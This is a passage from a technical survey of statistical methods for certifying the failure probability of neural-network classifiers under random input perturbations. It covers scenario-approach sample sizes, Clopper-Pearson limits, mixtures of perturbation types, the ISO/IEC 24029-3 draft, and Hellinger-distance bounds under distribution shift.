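Control engineers call this replacement the scenario approach. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out that the approach needs no model of the distribution or even of its range. The new problem is a linear program with one variable, and its solution is the smallest difference in the sample, $\hat r = \min_i g_j(\varepsilon_i)$.

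Anderson and Sojoudi prove that if $\hat r \ge 0$ and

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\tau}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 1\right),$$

then label $j$ overtakes the correct one with probability at most $\tau$, with confidence $1-\alpha$. For $\tau = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives 25,026 samples. The number does not depend on the size of the network or of the image.

The 2020 paper allows any perturbation distribution but assumes it is known. An extended version, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2022), assumes only that the assessor can sample from the distribution, as with recorded perturbations. It also covers several wrong labels by dividing $\tau$ and $\alpha$ by the number of wrong labels and drawing a new sample for each. For the nine wrong labels of an MNIST digit, with the settings above, this requires about 265,000 samples per label, or 2.4 million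 in total, which few assessors could record. Using the margin $g$ instead of separate score differences reduces the total to 25,026 samples for all nine labels, because the lowest margin in the sample solves the same kind of linear program.

Problems with more variables require more samples, because the 1 in the formula becomes $m$ when there are $m$ variables. DeepPAC, a related method from 2021, uses samples to fit a linear approximation of the score differences, with a coefficient for every pixel and every wrong label. On MNIST, this fit would require about 14 million samples for the same $\tau$ and $\alpha$.

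### Comparison with counting failures

The lowest margin in the sample is positive only if the classifier never fails on the sample, so the certificate is a test that allows no failures. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) gives a sharper sample size for scenario problems. With one variable, it reduces to $(1-\tau)^n \le \alpha$, the exact binomial rule for a sample without failures. This rule requires 11,508 samples, while Anderson and Sojoudi's formula requires 25,026. The underlying bound holds with equality for scenario problems that *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024) calls fully supported. Finding the minimum of a continuous margin is one of these problems, so a smaller sample would not give the same guarantee.

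The following table, calculated for 3,000 recorded perturbations at 95% confidence, compares the upper bounds on the failure probability.

| Failures in 3,000 draws | Anderson and Sojoudi | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00266 | 0.00100 |
| 1 | no certificate | 0.00158 |
| 4 | no certificate | 0.00305 |
| 8 | no certificate | 0.00481 |

Counting gives a tighter bound in every row. In the running example, only 1.7% of recordings with 3,000 draws would contain no failures, so Anderson and Sojoudi's method would almost never give a certificate. If the exact sample size replaces their formula, the two methods give the same bound when there are no failures, but only counting gives a bound when there are some.

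Unlike a count of failures, the optimisation gives a bound on the margin. If the lowest margin among 2,995 recordings is 0.4, then with 95% confidence at least 99.9% of perturbations leave the correct label ahead by 0.4 or more. This bound is useful when the assessor expects a further disturbance that can lower the margin by a limited amount.

Anderson and Sojoudi similarly compared their method with a Bayesian one that Zakrzewski published in 2004. Zakrzewski's method also requires a sample without failures, and it assumes beforehand that every failure probability is equally likely. On four MNIST networks, the two methods certified the same percentage of images in every setting, but only Anderson and Sojoudi's also gave a lower bound on the score difference.

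### The MNIST experiments

In their 2020 experiments, Anderson and Sojoudi compared the radii certified by their method and by *PROVEN*. For each of ten MNIST images, they chose a random wrong label and searched by bisection for the largest radius of uniform noise that each method would certify. *PROVEN* encloses the network's scores between linear functions and then bounds the probability for those functions. The table shows average radii for ReLU networks at $\tau = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$.

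| Hidden layers | *PROVEN* | Anderson and Sojoudi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0486 | 0.350 | 7 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0353 | 0.645 | 18 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0129 | 0.569 | 44 |

Their claim that the method certifies a radius nearly 50 times larger comes from the last row. The ratio was 64 for a four-layer network with tanh units. At this tolerance, sampling took 535 seconds for the largest ReLU network and *PROVEN* took 67. At a tolerance of 0.25, which requires only 101 samples, sampling took 1.5 seconds and *PROVEN* took 55.

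Much of the gap comes from *PROVEN*'s linear functions, which fit deep networks badly. On linear classifiers, where they are exact, the ratio was only about 1.6. *PROVEN*'s bound has no sampling error, but it requires noise that is Gaussian or independent from pixel to pixel. A sampled certificate is wrong with probability up to $10^{-5}$ at each radius the search tries, so with 20 radii the total error probability would be at most 0.0002.

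As a check, Anderson and Sojoudi drew over 48,000 fresh perturbations at the certified radii of the ReLU networks. At $\tau = 0.001$, the highest failure rate was 0.00006, so the bounds held but were more than 16 times the observed rates. A gap like this is expected from a test that allows no failures. A search based on Clopper-Pearson limits could have certified somewhat larger radii from the same number of draws.

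The extended version fixes the radius and compares lower bounds on the score difference. For two small networks, an exact method found an average distance of about 0.07 to the nearest failing perturbation, while sampling certified a radius of 0.1 at $\tau = 0.001$. A typical image therefore had failing perturbations inside the certified radius, but they were rare under uniform noise.

The figures for very small radii, where *PROVEN* appears to do better, are hard to interpret. For one network at radius 0.01 and $\tau = 0.25$, *PROVEN*'s lower bound averaged 69.4, while the lowest of 101 sampled differences averaged 37.1. The lowest of 25,026 averaged 36.9, so the differences hardly varied. The two methods were probably run on different random labels. At radius 0.1, the averages were −722 for *PROVEN* and 33.7 for sampling, a gap too large for the choice of labels to explain.

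None of these experiments used recorded noise. The samples came from a random number generator, which guarantees independence and an unchanging distribution.

### Confidence intervals from sorted values

*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same counting argument to a sample of images. For each image, a verification program finds the critical size, the largest radius within which no perturbation changes the label. The paper's "robustness margin" is a low quantile of these sizes, such as the radius up to which 95% of correctly classified images keep their label. It is a radius, unlike the margin $g$, which is a difference between scores.

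Let $\sigma = 0.05$ be the share of images allowed to fall short. The number of sampled critical sizes below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and $\sigma$, whatever the shape of the distribution of sizes. Kielhöfer and colleagues sort the sizes and report the interval from the $l$-th to the $u$-th smallest, where

$$l = B^{-1}(\alpha/2) + 1, \qquad u = B^{-1}(1-\alpha/2) + 1,$$

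and $B^{-1}$ is the quantile function of that binomial distribution. They compare this non-parametric interval with a parametric one, which assumes that the sizes follow a log-normal distribution.

They computed critical sizes for three MNIST networks on 1,000 images, drew samples of 10 to 850 values with replacement, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The non-parametric interval needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while the parametric interval, which assumes a log-normal distribution, needed about 100. With fewer than 20 images, the non-parametric interval often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. They checked the accuracy of the log-normal assumption on only these three networks, by comparison with the non-parametric result from 850 images of the same collection.

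With only 20 images, the binomial distribution gives a 36% chance that even the smallest critical size lies above the true 5% quantile, and a nominal 95% interval covers the quantile only about 63% of the time. A conservative estimate requires just a one-sided lower limit, and the smallest critical size is a valid lower limit at 95% confidence with at least 59 images.

The same method works for the margins of recorded perturbations. With 3,000 recordings, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.69% of perturbations leave a margin no lower than the fifth-lowest in the sample. A single very low margin can pull the minimum below zero but has little effect on the fifth-lowest value. The assessor must choose the rank before looking at the data.

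### Correlated recordings

Anderson and Sojoudi call the assumption of independent, identically distributed samples critical, and warn that correlation over time can violate it. Successive video frames are one example. If the noise stays the same for ten frames at a time, 3,000 frames contain only 300 different perturbations, and the 95% limit after a recording without failures is 0.0099 instead of 0.0010. A classifier with a failure probability of 0.001 would have no failures in such a recording 74% of the time, compared with 5% for independent draws.

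*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) shows that a sequence of $n$ draws, with any kind of dependence between them, misses an event of probability $\delta$ with probability at least $1 - n\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, a recording therefore needs at least 950 draws to have a 95% chance of containing the event. Independent draws require 2,995, and positively correlated draws usually require many more.

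If the dependence dies out after a known time, the assessor can thin the recording. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which uses recorded prediction errors to control a system, assumes that errors more than $M$ steps apart are independent. The recording must then be $M+1$ times as long, but the guarantee is unchanged. If the noise in a 30-frame-per-second video takes up to a second to become independent, $M$ is about 30, and the assessor would keep every 31st frame. Collecting 3,000 usable perturbations would then take about 52 minutes of video instead of 100 seconds. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends sample-size results for scenario problems to sequences whose dependence fades gradually, provided that the distribution does not change over time.

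The data may not show how large $M$ should be. Ordinary correlation between frames can vanish while rare failures still occur in clusters, and a recording with four failures contains little evidence about clustering. Deriving $M$ from the physics of the sensor is safer.

Thinning cannot remove an effect that never fades, such as a scratch on the lens, so a long recording from one camera supports a limit for that camera only. To make a claim about all cameras of the same model, the assessor has to sample cameras. If the network does not fail on one perturbation from each of 59 randomly chosen cameras, the limit on the failure rate is 5%. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 cameras, also without a failure.

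### Changes after the recording

The perturbation distribution may change after the recording, for example because a sensor ages or its users start working at night. The bound on the failure rate remains valid for the distribution that produced the recording, but it does not cover the new one.

Anderson and Sojoudi address the case of a finite list of possible distributions. The assessor draws a separate sample from each of the $q$ distributions, replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha/q$ and keeps the worst result. Dividing $\alpha$ is unnecessary if the assessor reports only the highest limit, because that limit is at least as high as the one for the condition with the highest true failure rate, which is valid with confidence $1-\alpha$. With recordings, the assessor could take one sample by day and one by night. Four failures in 3,000 daytime draws and nine in 3,000 night-time draws would give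 95% limits of 0.0031 and 0.0052 without the division, and the assessor would report 0.0052.

The repair covers only recorded conditions. To cover drift towards an unrecorded distribution, the assessor must assume how far the distribution can move.

New recordings can detect large changes but are poor at detecting small ones. If the failure probability in the running example doubled to 0.0027, a new recording of 3,000 draws would contain about eight failures on average instead of four. A test that flags a change at eight or more failures would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and miss the doubling 44% of the time. Computing a new limit from each new recording is therefore better than keeping the old one until a test detects a change.

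### Separating a perturbation from its clean image

Anderson and Sojoudi assume that noise $\varepsilon$ is added to a known clean input $x$, but a camera records only the sum $x + \varepsilon$. An engineer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by photographing a still scene $m$ times and subtracting the average picture from each exposure. Because the average contains some of the noise, the variance of these differences is only $1 - 1/m$ times the true variance.

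Subtracting the mean of $m$ exposures from each one makes the standard deviation too low, by about 5% when $m = 10$. If the margin in the running example responds in proportion to the perturbation, the apparent failure probability then falls from 0.00135 to 0.00078, and an upper limit computed from such data can lie below the true value. With 100 exposures, the apparent probability is 0.00128. Dividing the differences by $\sqrt{1-1/m}$ corrects the variance but not the shape of the distribution. The subtraction also removes any constant disturbance, such as the scratch.

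Noise can also depend on the image. The number of photons that reach a pixel is random, so the noise in a pixel usually grows with its brightness. Perturbations recorded in a dark scene would then be too weak for a bright one. Separate recordings at several brightness levels reduce this error, but they rely on a model of how noise depends on brightness.

The separation is unnecessary for the recorded scene itself. The assessor needs only the correct label, and can run the classifier on the exposures as they are and count its mistakes. The same method works for a random sample of labelled images from actual use, with one trial per image. The limit then applies to the average failure rate in use, including mistakes the classifier would have made without noise.

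## Known types of perturbation in unknown proportions

A recording of perturbations covers only the conditions in which an engineer made it. An assessor without a suitable recording may still know which types of perturbation will occur. A roadside camera, for example, has to cope with sensor noise, rain, fog and motion blur. Engineers can simulate each of these, but they may have no idea how often each will occur at a given site. The admissible set then contains every mixture of the listed types:

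$$\mathcal{A} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i\,\omega_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\},$$

where $\omega_i$ is the distribution of type $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of all perturbations. Reliability engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. Zhao mentions work on neural networks that uses the same concept, dividing the input space into parts and estimating from data how often inputs fall into each.

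### What the draft standard requires

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, also uses a list of perturbation types. ISO (2025) asks the assessor to derive the perturbations from the conditions in which the network will operate. The assessor should describe each type, its variability and its intensity, and justify the description. For thresholds, ISO requires the assessor to set them before the assessment and justify them in the documentation.

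During validation, the assessor must test each perturbation separately whenever possible, and must also test meaningful combinations. In one example from the draft, the assessor makes one test split by adding Gaussian noise to an image dataset and another by adding uniform noise. Both splits contain the same underlying images, so the division does not skew the comparison.

The example gives a failure rate for each of the two kinds of noise. ISO requires the assessor to compare the result for each part of the domain with that part's threshold, but provides no rule for combining the results into one bound for a camera that produces both kinds of noise.

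The clause on statistical reliability engineering, which is the closest to the methods described so far, covers ways to estimate the probability of violating a robustness property. Its two sampling examples are the splitting estimator of Webb and colleagues and the test of Tit and colleagues. A network counts as robust if the probability is below a critical value fixed beforehand. ISO lets the assessor choose that value and specifies no confidence level for the comparison. A conservative assessor would compare the upper confidence limit on the probability with the critical value.

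The text may still change. BSI opened the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), to public comment in Britain in February 2026, and ISO closed its national members' vote on 28 April. ISO's monthly bulletins (2026) do not list the standard among the final drafts circulated in June or July.

### The worst single type

Let $p_i = p(\omega_i)$ be the failure probability under type $i$ alone. The failure probability of a mixture is the weighted average

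$$p(\omega) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i \;\le\; \max_i p_i.$$

The overall failure probability is an average of the failure probabilities for each perturbation type, weighted by the types' proportions. It cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst case occurs when every perturbation is of the type most likely to cause failure, and the worst-case failure probability is the one for that type.

Suppose one type of perturbation in the running example produces the Gaussian margin and another produces the Laplace margin. The bound for unknown proportions is then the Laplace value of 0.0072, far below the bound of 1 when only the budget is known.

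In practice the assessor has only a sample for each type, and computes a 95% upper limit $U_i$ from each sample. The largest of these limits is itself a valid 95% limit for every mixture, however many types are on the list. The reason is the same as for the day and night recordings. The type $k$ with the highest true failure probability is fixed before the sampling starts, even if the assessor cannot name it, and the largest limit can be too low only if $U_k$ is too low:

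$$\Pr\big[\max_i U_i < \max_i p_i\big] \;\le\; \Pr[\,U_k < p_k\,] \;\le\; 0.05.$$

The assessor does not need to correct for multiple tests here, because the reported limit is the least favourable one, and adding a type to the list can only raise it. Corrections are necessary when a researcher can pick the most favourable of many results. The samples for different types need not be independent, so the assessor can use the same clean images for all of them. A correction would be necessary for a stronger claim, for example that every limit in a table of 15 is correct.

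### What a list of types costs

When the proportions are unknown, the bound is higher and more sampling is needed. A bound of 0.001 requires 2,995 failure-free draws for each type, so a list of 15 types requires 44,925.

A classifier with a failure probability of 0.0001 for every type would have only a 1% chance of completing all 44,925 draws without a failure. A more realistic plan is to take about 7,750 draws per type, or 116,000 in total, which allows up to three failures in each type. The same classifier would then have about an 88% chance of meeting the target. Running this many simulated perturbations is feasible for one image, but not always for thousands.

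Combinations add to the list of types. In a mixture, each perturbation belongs to one type, such as rain or blur. Pictures with both rain and blur have their own distribution, and a classifier that tolerates each separately may fail when they occur together. The 15 types form 105 pairs, which would require another 314,475 failure-free draws if the assessor considered all of them meaningful.

An assessor can treat "fog" as a single type only if they know how thick the fog usually is. Otherwise, they can list each intensity as a separate entry. With five levels for each of 15 types, the list has 75 entries and the test needs 224,625 draws. The bound then covers any mixture of the tested levels. It also covers the untested levels in between if the assessor can show that the failure probability rises steadily with intensity.

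Failure rates averaged over a dataset are harder to interpret than those for one image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of a standard network at radius 8/255, the average failure rate was higher under Gaussian noise, at 3.84%, than under uniform noise. If the proportions of the two are the same for every image, the average failure rate of the mixture is at most 3.84%, apart from sampling error. That limit may not hold if the proportions depend on the image. Suppose a classifier fails under fog on only one half of the images and under blur on only the other half. Each type has an average failure rate of 50%, but if fog occurs only with the first half and blur only with the second, the classifier always fails.

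Test splits like those in the ISO example would not reveal this problem, because each gives an average over the same images. The assessor can avoid it by taking the worst type for each image before averaging, or by treating each combination of scene and perturbation, such as fog on a motorway, as a separate type.

### Partly known proportions

Weather records might show that fog affects at most one picture in ten. Such a fact limits the share of one type and can lower the bound considerably. If $c_i$ is the highest possible share of type $i$, the bound is the solution of a linear program:

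$$\max_w \sum_i w_i\,U_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad 0 \le w_i \le c_i.$$

The assessor can solve it without software by giving the type with the highest limit as large a share as its cap allows, then doing the same for the type with the next highest limit, and so on until the shares add up to 1.

Take three types with limits of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, where the third type makes up at most 10% of cases. The third type receives its full 10% and the second receives the remaining 90%, so the bound is

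$$0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.004 = 0.0056.$$

In the running example, capping the Laplace type's share of perturbations at 10% lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.0072 to 0.0019, which is not far above the 0.00135 for purely Gaussian margins.

The bound of 0.0056 depends on two limits, and an error in either can make it too low. Because the limits must hold jointly, computing each at 95% confidence is no longer enough. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the three types and compute each limit at 98.3% confidence.

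Here, 97.5% confidence for each limit is enough. In the linear program with one capped share, some worst mixture for the true failure probabilities contains at most two types. Those types are fixed, even if the assessor does not know which they are, so the bound is valid whenever both of their limits are. With two capped shares, the worst mixture needs at most three types, and each further cap adds at most one. With no caps it needs only one, which is why the largest limit required no correction. The difference in the number of draws is moderate. If no failures are observed, a bound of 0.001 takes 3,688 draws at 97.5% confidence and 4,093 at 98.3%.

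### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound

Separate limits are wasteful when no test fails. A better method for that case comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers test the software that shuts down a reactor. This software must respond to several classes of event. The operator of Britain's Sizewell B power station had its software tested on 5,000 simulated events to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. The usual calculation assumes that the test contains each class in the same proportion as actual operation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) drops this assumption.

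Let $n_i$ be the number of tests of type $i$, all passed, and let $w_i$ be its share in operation. Their bound, with confidence $1-\alpha$, is

$$p(\omega) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

Bishop and Povyakalo derive it by approximating an optimisation problem, but a short direct proof is possible. Write $M$ for the largest ratio $w_i/n_i$, so that $n_i \ge w_i/M$ for every type. If the true failure probability $\sum_i w_i p_i$ were above the bound, then

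$$\sum_i n_i p_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i w_i p_i \;>\; \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If a classifier violates the bound, its probability of passing every test is $\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i}$, which is at most $e^{-\sum_i n_i p_i}$ and so less than $\alpha$. The proof requires independent tests and a fixed number of tests for each type.

An example from their paper shows how much a mismatch can raise the bound. A system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six of those tests belong to the third class. If the classes occur in the same proportions in operation as in the tests, the third class makes up 0.2% of events and the 95% bound is 0.001. If its share rises to 10.2%, at the expense of the most common class, the formula gives a bound of 0.051 and an exact calculation gives 0.040. A system that fails on 39% of third-class events and no others would pass all six tests about 5% of the time,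 and its overall failure probability would be $0.102 \times 0.39 \approx 0.040$.

Bishop and Povyakalo warn that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which sums $w_i^2/n_i$ over the classes, is not conservative. They report that it gives 0.0021 in this example, while evaluating the formula as printed gives 0.0060. Both figures are far below 0.040.

The proposed remedy is to test rare classes more than their expected share requires. With 300 extra tests of the third class, the bound stays at or below about 0.0023 if the share of any one class rises by up to ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests of every class, which increases the total number of tests by half, the bound remains 0.001.

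The same formula covers unknown proportions, because the assessor can replace each share $w_i$ with its cap $c_i$. Suppose the limits of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02 in the three-type example came from 2,995, 748 and 149 failure-free draws at 95% confidence. The linear program requires 97.5% confidence in each limit, which would raise its bound from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives 0.0040 from the same draws. The linear program's bound is looser because it allows the second and third types to both fail at their upper limits, although a classifier that bad would be very unlikely to pass both sets of tests.

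The formula is also useful for planning. To reach a target $\tau$, each type needs

$$n_i = \frac{c_i}{\tau}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

failure-free draws, so the total is proportional to the sum of the caps. For a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, 15 types without caps need almost 45,000 draws. If no type can exceed 20% of cases, about 9,000 are enough. If the assessor knows the proportions exactly, the caps add up to 1 and the total falls to about 3,000.

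The method applies only when every test succeeds. This requirement suits a reactor protection system, because engineers correct the software after any failure and restart the tests. Image classifiers usually fail on some perturbations, and the assessor then has to use the linear program with Clopper-Pearson limits.

### Types missing from the list

The main objection to all these bounds is that the list may be incomplete. Nobody may have thought of insects on the lens or a flickering street lamp, and the tests contain no information about how the classifier handles them. If unlisted types make up a share $\delta$ of perturbations and $U$ is the bound for the listed ones, the best general bound is

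$$p(\omega) \;\le\; (1-\delta)\,U + \delta,$$

because the classifier might fail on every unlisted perturbation. With $U = 0.001$, an unlisted share of just 1% raises the bound to 0.011. More tests of the listed types would hardly lower it.

The ISO draft deals with missing types mainly through procedure. It has engineers derive perturbations from the intended domain and also work "bottom-up", collecting data on failures in the field to discover unknown categories. If they identify new risks during development, they must set and justify new thresholds. Once the network is in operation, they must regularly collect representative data and check it against the thresholds used in validation, more often for high-risk applications. ISO also acknowledges that no list of ways to specify perturbations can be exhaustive, because they depend so much on the use case.

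These rules make engineers more likely to find a missing type eventually, but they do not bound its effect before then. A type that makes up 0.5% of perturbations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 598 independent field recordings. Someone must then recognise it as new, which is easier for an insect on the lens than for an unfamiliar kind of sensor noise.

Field recordings can also provide an upper limit on $\delta$. If 2,995 independent recordings contain no unlisted type, $\delta$ is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. However, an assessor with that many recordings could run the classifier on them and bound the failure probability directly, without a list. That direct bound applies only to the proportions at the time of recording. The list is still useful if those proportions change, for example when the operator moves the camera to a foggier site, because the largest limit across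 the listed types holds for any proportions of those types.

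## Distributions within a set distance of a reference

A list of perturbation types covers a camera that moves to a foggier site, but not a sensor whose noise changes as it ages. An engineer may still believe that the old sensor's noise resembles the new one's, or that a simulator is roughly right. An assessor can turn this belief into an admissible set by choosing a reference distribution $\omega_0$, a distance $D$ between distributions and a radius $\rho$:

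$$\mathcal{A} = \{\omega : D(\omega,\omega_0) \le \rho\}.$$

At radius zero, the set contains only $\omega_0$. As the radius grows, the worst-case failure probability rises from the reference value $p_0 = p(\omega_0)$ towards 1. How fast it rises depends on which distance is used, because two distributions can be close under one distance and far apart under another.

### The Hellinger bound

The Hellinger distance compares two densities point by point. If $\omega$ has density $q$ and $\omega_0$ has density $q_0$, it is

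$$H(\omega,\omega_0) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{q_0}\big)^2} = \sqrt{1-\int\sqrt{q\,q_0}}.$$

It equals 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible perturbations.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound how much a network's average loss can rise within a given Hellinger distance. The loss can be any quantity between 0 and some maximum $M$. Let $\mu$ be its mean and $v$ its variance under the reference distribution. Then every $\omega$ within distance $\rho$ satisfies

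$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[\ell] \;\le\; \mu + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{v} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M-\mu-\frac{v}{M-\mu}\right],$$

provided that

$$\rho^2 \le 1-\left[1+\frac{(M-\mu)^2}{v}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

For larger radii, only the trivial bound $M$ remains. The theorem requires no information about the network's internals, so it applies to networks of any size.

The proof treats the square root of a density as a vector of length 1. Write $\psi=\sqrt q$ and $\psi_0=\sqrt{q_0}$. The inner product of these vectors is $\kappa = \int\psi\psi_0 = 1-H^2$, which is how the distance enters. Let $f = M-\ell$, and let $m$ and $s$ be the means of $f$ and $f^2$ under $\omega_0$. The Gram matrix of $\psi$, $\psi_0$ and $f\psi_0$, which lists all their inner products, is

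$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\kappa&t\\ \kappa&1&m\\ t&m&s\end{pmatrix},\qquad t=\int \psi f\psi_0.$$

A Gram matrix never has a negative determinant. Here the determinant is quadratic in the unknown $t$, and this property forces $t \ge \kappa m - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,v}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality also gives $t \le \sqrt{m\,\mathbb{E}_\omega[f]}$. If the lower limit on $t$ is not negative, combining the two yields

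$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[M-\ell] \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\kappa m-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,v}\big)^2}{m}.$$

Setting $\kappa = 1-\rho^2$ and $m = M-\mu$, then rearranging, gives the theorem. The condition on $\rho$ ensures that the lower limit on $t$ is not negative. Weber and colleagues adapted the idea from quantum chemistry, where researchers use Gram matrices to bound physical quantities.

### An exact worst case for failures

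When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes much simpler. Write the reference failure probability as $p_0=\sin^2 a$. Substituting $M=1$, $\mu = p_0$ and $v=p_0(1-p_0)$ gives

$$\sup_{H(\omega,\omega_0)\le\rho} p(\omega) = \sin^2\!\big(a+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big).$$

The equals sign needs a separate argument, because the theorem only provides an upper bound. Let $\omega$ fail with probability $\sin^2 b$. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separately to the failing perturbations and to the rest gives

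$$1-H^2 \;\le\; \sin a\sin b+\cos a\cos b = \cos(b-a).$$

A distribution within distance $\rho$ therefore has $b \le a+\arccos(1-\rho^2)$. A distribution at distance $\rho$ reaches this limit if its density is the reference density multiplied by one constant on the failing perturbations and by a smaller constant on the others. The worst-case failure rate becomes 1 when the limit reaches a right angle. This happens at $\rho^2 = 1-\sqrt{p_0}$, where Weber and colleagues' condition also stops holding.

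In the running example, $p_0=0.00135$ and $a\approx0.0368$. A radius of 0.1 adds 0.1415 to the angle $a$, so the worst-case failure probability is $\sin^2(0.1783)\approx0.031$, about 23 times $p_0$. Most of this increase has little to do with the classifier. Even if the classifier never failed under $\omega_0$, the bound would be $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)=0.0199$, because a distribution at distance 0.1 can put nearly 2% of its probability on perturbations that $\omega_0$ never produces.

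The formula increases with $p_0$ and depends on the classifier only through $p_0$, so two networks tested with the same reference and radius rank in the same order by the bound as by $p_0$. The bound can be used to judge how far to trust a measured failure rate, but it cannot be used to tell whether one of two networks with the same $p_0$ is more vulnerable to a change in the noise.

### Adding the sampling error

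The assessor rarely knows $p_0$ exactly. Suppose that a sample from $\omega_0$ gives an upper limit $U$ with confidence $1-\alpha$. Because the worst case increases with $p_0$, the assessor can put $U$ in its place:

$$p(\omega) \;\le\; \sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt U+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big)\quad\text{for all }\omega\text{ with }H(\omega,\omega_0)\le\rho.$$

This holds with the same confidence $1-\alpha$. The limit $U$ accounts for the sampling error, and the angle $\arccos(1-\rho^2)$ accounts for the distribution error. Recorded perturbations can serve as the reference sample, and $\rho$ then limits how far the noise may have drifted since the recording.

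The next table, calculated for the running example, compares a known $p_0$ with the 95% limit of 0.00305 from 3,000 recordings.

| Hellinger radius | Known $p_0 = 0.00135$ | Sampled limit $U = 0.00305$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00135 | 0.00305 |
| 0.01 | 0.0026 | 0.0048 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.216 |

At a radius of 0.01, both errors matter. At 0.1, an unlimited number of recordings would lower the bound only from 0.038 to 0.031, so the assessor would gain more from evidence that supports a smaller radius.

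Weber and colleagues' own finite-sample version covers any bounded loss. They use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the mean and a second inequality to bound the variance, then substitute both bounds into the theorem. A Hellinger ball around the recorded sample would not work, because every continuous distribution is at distance 1 from a finite list of points. For four failures in 3,000 draws and a radius of $\rho=0.1$, their method gives a 95% bound of 0.069, compared with 0.038 when the Clopper-Pearson limit is used instead. The corollary as printed gives 0.045, but it appears to lack the Hoeffding correction to the first term. At $\rho=0$, the printed version reduces to the observed failure rate, which is not a valid upper limit.

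In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) account for both errors in language models that retrieve documents before they answer. They use a set of test questions to compute an upper confidence limit on the risk of a poor answer, then extend the limit to questions from a distribution that differs from the test distribution by a bounded amount.

### Experiments with the Hellinger bound

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for large networks, including EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. They also tested two language networks, one on 2,000 Yelp reviews and the other on 10,000 sentence pairs. They describe the ImageNet certificates as the first of this kind at that scale to be tighter than the trivial bound.

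These certificates concern changes in the distribution of images and labels, not noise on one image, but the mathematics is the same. In one test, Weber and colleagues made 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some of which removed or added classes. The certificates held, with a clear gap between them and the measured errors. Weber and colleagues say the gap arises because random changes are unlikely to hit the worst case and because the certificate also covers every other change of the same size, including changes to the images within a class.

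On a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the certificates were nearly tight. Digits from 0 to 4 were green and those from 5 to 9 were red in the training images, and the colours were swapped in the test images. The network had learned to tell the two groups apart by colour. It made no mistakes on the training distribution and failed once the colours changed. Weber and colleagues mixed the two distributions, taking a share $\gamma$ from the training distribution, and calculated the mixture's Hellinger distance from the training distribution as $\sqrt{1-\sqrt\gamma}$.

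The formula for failures explains the close fit. With $p_0=0$, it gives a worst case of $1-(1-\rho^2)^2$. At this distance, that equals $1-\gamma$, which is exactly the failure rate of a network that fails on every swapped image. For example, if 10% of images have swapped colours, the distance is 0.227 and both the bound and the failure rate are 10%. The experiment confirms that the worst case can occur, but the experimenters built the distribution around the network's one weakness.

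### What a radius of 0.1 covers

A distance of 0.1 has no obvious physical meaning. For comparison, the Gaussian margin of the running example and the Laplace margin with the same mean and variance are 0.122 apart, so a radius of 0.1 is too small to cover this change of shape. A radius of 0.122 covers it but gives a bound of 0.044, about six times the Laplace margin's failure probability of 0.0072.

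Lowering the mean of the Gaussian margin by 0.28 standard deviations also produces a distance of 0.1, but it raises the failure probability to only 0.0033, about a tenth of the worst case. The worst-case distribution instead moves about 3% of the probability into the failing region and otherwise keeps the reference density almost unchanged, apart from a constant factor.

These distances are between distributions of the margin. Distances between distributions of the perturbations themselves are usually much larger, because independent differences accumulate. Weber and colleagues show that if the distributions of two independent draws each differ by $\rho$, the distribution of the pair differs by $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$, so 0.1 becomes 0.141. If Gaussian noise acts independently on each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and a fault shifts every value by a tenth of the noise's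 standard deviation, the distance is 0.989. In the running example, any radius above 0.981 gives a bound of 1, so this shift would make the certificate useless even though the eye might not notice it.

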